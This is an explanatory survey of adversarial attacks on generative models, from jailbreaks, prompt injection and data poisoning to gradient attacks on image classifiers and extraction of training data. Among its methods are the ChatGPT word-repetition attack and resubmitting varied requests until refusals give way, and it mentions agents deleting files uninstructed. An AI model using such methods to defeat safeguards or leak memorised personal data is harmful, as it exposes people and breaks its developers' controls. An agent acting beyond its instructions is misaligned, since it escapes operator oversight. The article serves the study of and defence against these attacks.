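# Adversarial attacks on generative AI models and how they evolve over time

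## What an adversarial attack on a generative model is

An adversarial attack is an input, a piece of training data or a change to a model that is designed to make the model misbehave or leak information. Generative models, which are trained to produce text, images, audio or other content, are vulnerable to all three. For example, a chatbot takes in whatever its users type, its developer trained it on text that strangers wrote, and anyone can alter its weights (the numbers set during training) if the developer publishes them.

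Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The field is older than chatbots and took shape around programs that sort images into categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of the field, AI 100-2, whose latest final edition came out in March 2025. That edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the subject to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Working out part of a model's weights from its answers is an adversarial attack, whereas breaking into a server to copy them is an ordinary computer crime.

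### How a model learns, and what it reads

A large language model (LLM) continues text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

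In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next in a huge body of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers scrape most of this text from the web, where an attacker can publish pages or buy a lapsed domain that a published dataset still points to.

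After pre-training alone, a model continues a request for malware about as readily as a request for a cake recipe. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually start by training the LLM to imitate answers that people have written. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the LLM generates answers to prompts, and training reinforces those that the second model scores highly. This process makes the LLM likely to refuse the kinds of request that the training covered, but it does not reliably remove what the LLM learned earlier, so many attacks try to recover an existing ability. Many developers therefore add a guard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

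Most attacks on deployed LLMs depend on how an application assembles the model's input. On a financial help page, for example, the developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally don't see. When a user asks about a company's cash flow, the application searches a document store and adds two reports that look relevant to the input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives the instructions, question and reports as a single stream of tokens.

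Markers in the stream can show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved page, but the architecture doesn't enforce this learned tendency. If one of the reports contains an order addressed to the model, the model receives it in the same stream as the developer's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. LLMs have no equivalent because, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

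The same flaw does more harm in an agent, a system in which a model plans, calls tools and acts over several steps. The software runs the tool the model picks and adds the result to the model's input, where it influences the next choice. A hostile web page can therefore make the agent send an email or delete a file, whereas in a plain chatbot it could only lead to bad text.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which work differently. During training, the developer adds noise to pictures in steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, using a numerical version of the user's prompt to steer each step towards an image that fits the words. Attackers still have much the same ways to interfere, because the training pictures and captions come largely from the web and the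 user writes the prompt.

### Three questions that sort the attacks

One can classify nearly any attack by the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, and whether the attack happens during training or use.

Attackers want forbidden output, control of the system, private data, a copy of the model, or disruption. Vassilev and colleagues group these goals under four headings, counting theft of the model and theft of data together as privacy compromises. Control falls under "integrity" and disruption under "availability", both old terms from computer security. The fourth heading, misuse, covers forbidden output and applies only to generative models. The edition's taxonomy for predictive systems, such as spam filters, has no such category because a spam filter's output isn't dangerous.

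An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's weights, or an outside resource that the model will read, or may only be able to send queries, as any customer can. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has access to the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. There are also levels of access between these two, and they affect results. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats an attacker who sees the probability of each possible token separately from one who sees only the finished text.

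White-box attacks are relevant even to commercial models whose weights are secret. Testers use them to find out how a system fares against the worst case, and an attack developed on a model with public weights sometimes works on a closed one as well.

The table below classifies the main families of attack along these axes. It follows the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues but merges some of their finer divisions.

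| Family | What the attacker wants | Access the attacker needs | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Forbidden output | Queries | In use |
| Direct prompt injection | Control of an application, or its hidden instructions | Queries | In use |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control, private data or disruption | A document, web page or tool output that the model will read | In use |
| Training-data extraction | Private data | Queries | In use |
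| Membership inference | Private data: was this record in the training set? | Queries, ideally with probabilities | In use |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model, or facts about its design | Queries, often many | In use |
| Data poisoning | Control, forbidden output or disruption | Part of the training data | In training |
| Model poisoning | Control or private data | The weights, before the victim adopts the model | In training |
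| Fine-tuning circumvention | Forbidden output | The weights, or a service for further training | In further training after release |
| Forced computation | Disruption through slow or costly answers | Queries, or a document that the model will read | In use |

Backdoors span the rows on poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. The attacker plants it during training and exploits it once the model is in use, perhaps months later. An attacker can also poison the document store of a RAG system. This does not alter the model's weights, and the planted text takes effect when the model reads it, so the taxonomy groups this attack with indirect prompt injection.

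Seven of the ten rows describe attacks on a model already in use, and most of those require only what a paying customer has. Prompt injection is the only attack that appears under all four goals in the edition's index. People who build applications also rank it high. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put it first in the August 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks, for the third time running. However, SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes that recorded incidents are relatively few. The OWASP list covers risks, not only attacks, so some entries, such as misinformation, need no attacker.

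On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft successor to the taxonomy under a new number, SP 2400-102. The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until December 18, 2026, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final one. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that an executive order of September 2026 imposed this change in terminology on federal agencies.

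### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely, and often interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. An indirect prompt injection arrives in a document, web page or tool output.

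Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually differ in who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues put it, the user goes against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a third party goes against the intent of the user, who may never notice. This distinction doesn't cover direct prompt injection, where the user overrides the instructions of the application's developer. For example, a customer who talks a shop's assistant into revealing its system prompt has injected instructions without asking for anything that safety training forbids.

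Some attacks are both injections and jailbreaks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate an attack's entry route from its objective, and count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that rule, a web page that makes a coding agent write malware would be a jailbreak. An email that makes an assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger need not be, because the assistant is allowed to forward mail.

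The distinction matters for defence. Safety training and guard classifiers look for harmful content, which is sensible against jailbreaks. But the words "forward these messages" are harmless in themselves. The problem is where the instruction came from, and a model cannot reliably identify the origin of text within a single stream of tokens. A model that refuses every dangerous question could therefore still leak its user's mail.

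### Extraction and membership inference

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output passages or images that it memorised in training. Membership inference means testing whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data.

The yes or no can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model on the notes of patients with one disease, then proof that a person's note was in the set is a diagnosis. The simplest test relies on the fact that models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. The attacker computes the average loss on the record,

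L(x) = −(1/n) · [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and guesses "member" if the result falls below some threshold. On its own this is a crude test, because any model finds a common phrase easy to predict, whether or not that exact phrase was in its training set. Better versions compare the loss with what one would expect from models that never saw the record.

Attackers also combine the two attacks, which may be why people mix them up. In an extraction attack on GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, researchers prompted the model with many openings and then used membership inference to pick out the outputs that came from the training set.

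A third term, model inversion, means reconstructing private inputs or attributes from a model's outputs or internals, though some regulators use it for extraction in general. Definitions vary between institutions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, used its own when it wrote about these threats in 2024. Model extraction instead targets the model's weights and design.

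### Attacks on a model and crimes committed with one

Whether misuse of a generative model counts as an adversarial attack depends on whether the user gets around a safeguard, and has little to do with how bad the outcome is. A fraudster who has a chatbot polish an email in fluent Danish, and then uses it to cheat a pensioner, has attacked the pensioner. The model worked as its developer intended and no safeguard failed. If the fraudster first has to trick the model out of a refusal, that step is an adversarial attack, whatever crime follows. The same harmful text may therefore involve an attack on one company's model and none on another's, if the second company never trained its model to refuse.

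Models also misbehave without an attacker, and with agents the two cases can be hard to distinguish. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is guidance from three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), on agents that break out of their assigned tasks. It reserves the term "SI control incident" for significant "uninstructed" actions, those that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, deleting files because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor counts as instructed, since somebody told the agent to do it, while deleting the same files on the agent's own initiative does not. An investigator would need the full text that the agent had read beforehand to determine which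 had happened, because the log of deletions alone would not show it.

### Attack success rate, and why attackers try again

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which it achieves its goal. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts for each of 100 forbidden requests, and 200 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 4%. If those successes are spread over 60 of the requests, the rate per request is 60%. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one is being reported to interpret it.

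An attack's measured success also depends on what counts as success. Some automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with agreement, but the rest of the reply can be useless, so counting the opening alone can overstate success. With agents, checking only the final answer can understate it. Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks against two small models in a common agent set-up and found that a low success rate on final answers could hide serious trouble in earlier steps. A filter may catch the last message when the plan, the memory or the tool calls are already unsafe.

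How well a defence appears to work depends on who attacks it and how. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, and it can be thorough or superficial. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat a particular defence, as a real opponent's would be. Work on image classifiers had shown before 2020 that only adaptive tests are very informative. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for static attacks on two defences, one that marks trusted text with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When they let a search procedure adapt to the same two defences, the rate rose above 95%.

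Even a genuine 1% offers less protection than it seems to, because nobody has to stop after one try. An LLM usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail now and succeed a minute later. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th try and reaches 95% at about 300 tries and 99% at 459. If a defender cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries instead of 100 to reach 63%. This helps against someone typing each prompt by hand, but only modestly against an attacker who uses a script.

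The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and that assumption can fail in either direction. When the chance of success differs between targets, applying the formula to the average overstates how many will eventually fall. For example, if one forbidden request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average rate is 1%, but repeating the requests achieves nothing. The formula can also understate an attacker's success, because attackers learn from failures and their later tries may be much more likely to work. Defenders can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but these measures do little against a web page with malicious instructions planted in it, because each assistant that reads the page is another try. At a success rate of 0.1% per reading, a page that 10,000 assistants read would hijack about ten of them.

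Vassilev and colleagues warn for similar reasons that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck can do. Vassilev has since proved a stronger claim, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof, which NIST (2026) announced in June, extends Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems on the limits of systems with finitely many rules. It doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, and developers can still make the search slow and expensive. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that they harden their systems until an attacker needs a flaw nobody else knows about.

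## 2013 to 2020: attacks on image classifiers and the lesson about adaptive attackers

Spammers were disguising words to get past filters long before anyone attacked a chatbot. Around 2013, two groups showed how to evade classifiers systematically, using their gradients to choose which parts of an input to change. Most methods for attacking and testing generative models grew out of the research that followed, nearly all of which used small images.

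### Small changes that flip the answer

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. These programs counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure and computed a score from the counts. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack used only additions. At each step, it used the gradient of the score to choose the keywords that would lower the score fastest, then added them. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions almost always made malware pass as harmless.

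The attack also worked without full knowledge of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues had the classifier label 100 files, a fifth as many as it was trained on, and trained a substitute on them. Files that fooled the substitute fooled the original classifier nearly as often as files built with full knowledge of it.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than the other classifiers because the search for attacks stalled. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient that guided the search was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, many more attacks succeeded. Later researchers repeatedly mistook a stalled search for a secure model.

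The second group worked on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Szegedy and colleagues solved this approximately, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the model's loss on the label l. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

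Adversarial changes harm classifiers far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images barely readable still left a classifier with 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also transferred between models. Examples made for one small network fooled a differently sized one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never fooled it. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data.

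### Why small changes add up

Some researchers had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear models. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the effects push the score the same way. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score shifts by

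ε · m · n

For 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see. If the score feeds a logistic function, moving it from +0.5 to −0.5 cuts the probability of the correct class from 62% to 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if every weight has magnitude 0.1. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images.

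This argument led to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the model's loss on the correct label, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence on them was 97.6%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an example in which ε = 0.007 was enough to make a larger network misclassify a photograph.

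The method takes one step, and so assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same all the way. As Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its inventors were after speed and made no attempt to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

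xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Testers usually run PGD from several random starting points, in case one gets stuck.

### Three rounds of broken defences

By 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers were trying to detect and reject such examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them.

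Most of the detectors had looked good because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, which monitored the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple methods such as fast gradient sign. Carlini and Wagner tested it with a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of those examples and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images. They then defeated the detector completely by merging it with the classifier into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", and searching for images that this function would put in a wrong class other than the extra one.

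Another detector worked because of a quirk of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The borders of MNIST images are almost always blank, and ordinary attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, clean and attacked images did not differ in this way. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the borders unchanged.

The most effective detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answers still agreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Stopping there would have made the defence look stronger than it was. They found that their loss function was poorly suited to gradient search, replaced it with an average over several copies of the network with random parts switched off, and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10, the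 changes to the images had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, but they were still invisible.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to attackers. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

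A gradient attack uses the slope of the model's error to work out how to change an image so that the error grows. If a defence makes the error change in steps, the slope is zero almost everywhere and the attack gets no direction to follow, although the model can still be fooled. "Thermometer encoding" did this by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel leave the row unchanged, but some flip a digit. The designers built a special attack for this format, and their model kept 50% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero for the same size of change.

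Other defences used randomness to hide the gradient. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers tested it against attacks tuned to a small, fixed set of resizings, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random resizings, and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

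Hidden gradients leave signs in test results. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has more information. An attack with no limit on the size of the change may still fail, even though the attacker could replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results, where a version with extra training scored 80% against their white-box attack but only 67% against examples copied from another model.

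Athalye and colleagues therefore set out what a proper test requires. The attacker designs the attack after the defence is final, knows how the defence works, and has to respect only its stated limits, such as a maximum change per pixel. If the defenders then patch the system, someone has to design a new attack against the patched version. Nasr and colleagues applied this adaptive-attack standard to twelve LLM defences in 2025.

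Researchers quickly adopted this standard, at least in form. Almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen of these newer defences from the main machine learning conferences and broke all of them.

This time the original tests had looked good because the attacks, though described as adaptive, were not properly fitted to the defences being tested. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, which made the output jump unpredictably. Its designers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps, left out black-box attacks that query the model directly, and reported 50.0% accuracy for their best version. Tramèr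 and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

A detector called "The Odds are Odd" failed for a subtler reason. It added noise to an image and flagged the image if the model's scores moved too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. It caught 71.4% of them in the original tests. But the designers used standard attacks, which tend to produce images that are either unusually fragile or classified with unusual confidence, and both traits make the images easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even under noise, and the detector caught none of them.

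One defence that relied on random sampling misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same unaltered image until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and concluded that the weakness lay in how people tested their defences. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they also argued that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. A published robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how much effort and skill went into attacking the defence. Athalye and colleagues had also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

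### Adversarial training and its price

The most robust of the nine defences from 2018 was adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct answers for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. The training cut a network's error rate on examples made with this method from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the result did not show how the network would perform against stronger attacks.

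Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, within a set S of permitted changes, that most raises the loss on an image x with correct label y. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the data. If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the model.

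Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. They had some evidence that this was good enough. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images, the runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a model that withstood PGD should withstand those attacks too.

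Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence, measured 47%, and could not refute the original claims. The method probably held up better because it lowers the loss that the attacker is trying to raise and leaves the gradient usable, so gradient-based attacks can test it meaningfully. Training against a weak attack undermines the defence. A model that used thermometer encoding and was trained against its designers' own weaker attack kept 30% accuracy against a strong one, less than with adversarial training alone.

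Even so, at 46% accuracy the model got more than half of the attacked images wrong, at a time when ordinary networks classified about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The method also required considerably larger networks and several extra gradient computations per training update to run the attack. A model trained against small changes to every pixel gained only limited resistance to other kinds of change. As of 2018, the method was also difficult to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

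Making a classifier robust can also lower its accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting and argued that robust models learn different features from standard ones. Goodfellow's linear case suggests why. A classifier can gain accuracy by adding up many faint clues, but an attacker can flip those clues together with tiny changes, so a robust classifier has to give some of them up. Tsipras and colleagues also found a benefit in that the remaining features match human perception better.

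Many researchers studied invisible changes to tiny pictures, although a real attacker would rarely bother with them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by several of the same researchers, gives a reason for this work that has little to do with security. Even when a model outperforms people on ordinary images, an attacker can often push its accuracy far below that of an uninformed person, which suggests that the model makes decisions in a fundamentally different way than people do.

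### What changes when the model writes text

The small-change problem is still largely unsolved, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025, revised 2026). They argue that adversarial problems with LLMs are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Pixel values are almost continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, such as brightening a pixel by 1%. Tokens are discrete, so no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", and a gradient computed between tokens may poorly predict the effect of replacing one token with another. Researchers adapted gradient search to text in 2023, but Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

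Jailbreak research also has no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Image research needs a limit because the correct answer depends on the picture, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack. A jailbreak can use any input, including a long role-play or a conversation over many turns, because the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful output, whatever the user types. In some studies the attacker may even retrain the model. Without a common limit, it is difficult to compare two defences or to prove anything about either.

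Success is also harder to define for attacks on generative models than for attacks on image classifiers. A misclassified digit is plainly wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so attackers have no exact loss to maximise and defenders have none to minimise. Researchers commonly use another LLM to judge the answers. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge too. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same cases that the judge misses. Testers also have to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. When a company updates a closed model without notice, researchers can no longer repeat their earlier tests.

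Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier must say "cat" for some pictures and not for others, whereas a chatbot need only never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split such a request into innocent-looking questions. They also respond to the objection that newer models are plainly harder to attack, saying that the average case has improved but the worst case barely has. That distinction seems right, since average results often misled people in the image work, but the claim about the worst case is the hardest to check when nobody can search for it reliably.

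Automated attacks on image classifiers were better than people at finding worst-case inputs, which is why PGD could serve as both a test and a training method. For LLMs, Rando and colleagues point to 2024 results in which people writing prompts by hand still beat the algorithms. Successful prompts often used personas, persuasion or a gradual build-up over several turns, which are all hard to express as a quantity to optimise. Defenders therefore lack a reliable way to find the worst-case attack, which is the inner step of the min-max problem, and mostly train their models on known attacks.

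## From 2020: extracting training data, personal information and the model itself

An attacked image classifier gives a wrong answer, but a model that generates text can also reveal passages of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2 using only its outputs and the probabilities it assigned to them. Until then, many experts had thought that large models copied too little of their training data to matter. Researchers have since extracted photographs, contact details and nearly complete novels from newer models, and have copied parts of the models themselves.

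### Why models memorise

Pre-training rewards a model for correctly predicting its training text, which it could do perfectly if it stored every passage word for word. The text is far too large to store, so the model mostly learns patterns that help it predict many passages. But no pattern helps it predict a random string, such as a computer-generated identifier, so it can predict such a string only by storing it.

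The experts were doubtful because they associated memorisation with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training text than on new text. GPT-2 hardly overfitted, since its average loss was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text. But Carlini and colleagues found that a small number of training passages had abnormally low loss.

Repetition and model size both strongly affect whether training text can be extracted. One web page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the part that all the links shared and had it complete the link 10,000 times. The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, produced every link that appeared at least 33 times on the page, but missed three that appeared 17 times or fewer. A version with 345 million weights produced about half of the links, and the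 smallest version produced none.

All of these repetitions were on a single page. In the study, a string is "k-eidetic memorised" if the model can produce it and at most k training documents contain it. The links had k = 1 despite the repetitions, so deleting duplicate pages would not have removed them.

Training on the same text several times has a similar effect. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that more training data could be extracted from models that had made more passes over it. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, since long training makes a small, cheap model perform like a larger one.

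### Generating and ranking

To attack GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues first generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens. They generated a third with no prompt, a third with no prompt and extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from snippets of 5 to 10 tokens of web text. They then ranked the passages by signs of memorisation. The obvious sign is a low average loss L(x), which the simplest membership test also uses.

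Loss alone worked badly. Of 100 highly ranked passages that the model had started from nothing, only nine contained memorised text. GPT-2 also gave high probability to dull text, such as one sentence repeated over and over. The solution was to compare the loss with a second measure of how predictable the passage was. One such measure was its size after compression by zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

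score(x) = L(x) / zlib(x)

Zlib compresses repetitive text very well, so such text no longer gets a suspiciously low score. A passage that GPT-2 predicts well but zlib compresses poorly is probably memorized. With web snippets as prompts, 67 of the 100 candidates chosen by this score were copies of training text.

Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 candidates against the training data with OpenAI's help and confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples. Sixteen contained contact details of private individuals. The examples also included an 87-character random string from a single document and a piece of source code that the researchers could extend to 1,450 lines.

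These figures are a lower bound, partly because a slightly different prompt can extract much more. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but gave 799 when the prompt began with "pi is".

Since GPT-2's training data came from the public web, the attack revealed no secrets. It could still do harm, because a phone number posted for one purpose can turn up in an unrelated conversation, or remain in the model after its owner has deleted the page. GPT-2 also mixed memorised facts. One output described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer.

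The same two steps work on image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each with Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so when many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised the original. This method recovered near-copies of about 100 training images, some of them photographs of identifiable people. It succeeded for about 0.03% of the captions, even though the researchers had picked images that were especially likely to leak.

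### What chat training hid

Nasr and colleagues thought earlier attacks had looked weaker than they were because checking whether an output was training data was slow. They collected nine terabytes of published web text and automatically searched it for exact matches with model outputs of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. To choose this threshold, they compared recent news articles with older text, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that number.

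Researchers distinguish *extractable* from *discoverable* memorisation. A passage is extractable if an attacker without access to the training set can find a prompt that makes the model output it. A passage is discoverable if the model outputs it when prompted with the text that immediately preceded it in the training data. Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, and developers often test for it.

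At first, ChatGPT seemed unusually safe. When prompted with short random snippets, only 0.02% of its output tokens were part of a 50-token passage copied from training data, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without conversational training. Nasr and colleagues then found that when they made ChatGPT repeat a single word, it eventually began producing other text. Most was nonsense, but some was training data. They suspected that long repetition had a similar effect on the model to the marker between documents in its training data, after which it starts on something unrelated.

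This attack made ChatGPT emit training data about 150 times as often as before. It recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for $200, the longest more than 4,000 characters. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor both addressed this kind of leak in 2024. In its opinion, the Board stated that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

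A follow-up test showed that an ordinary audit would have missed most of the memorized text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had produced all of them under attack. The model without conversational training completed 75%. Chat training had therefore changed which prompts brought out the text but left most of it in the weights.

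*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, reports extracting 27,171 passages for the same $200. The repetition attack worked much less well on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, extracting 23 passages for $113. A second attack used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. It turned ChatGPT back into a program that simply continues text. The best version extracted training data in more than 23% of attempts and could target particular news articles. OpenAI blocked the repetition attack, but the fine-tuning attack is harder to stop without restricting the service.

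### Nearly whole books from commercial models

The ChatGPT passages were short. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers submitted random variations of the request until the model complied.

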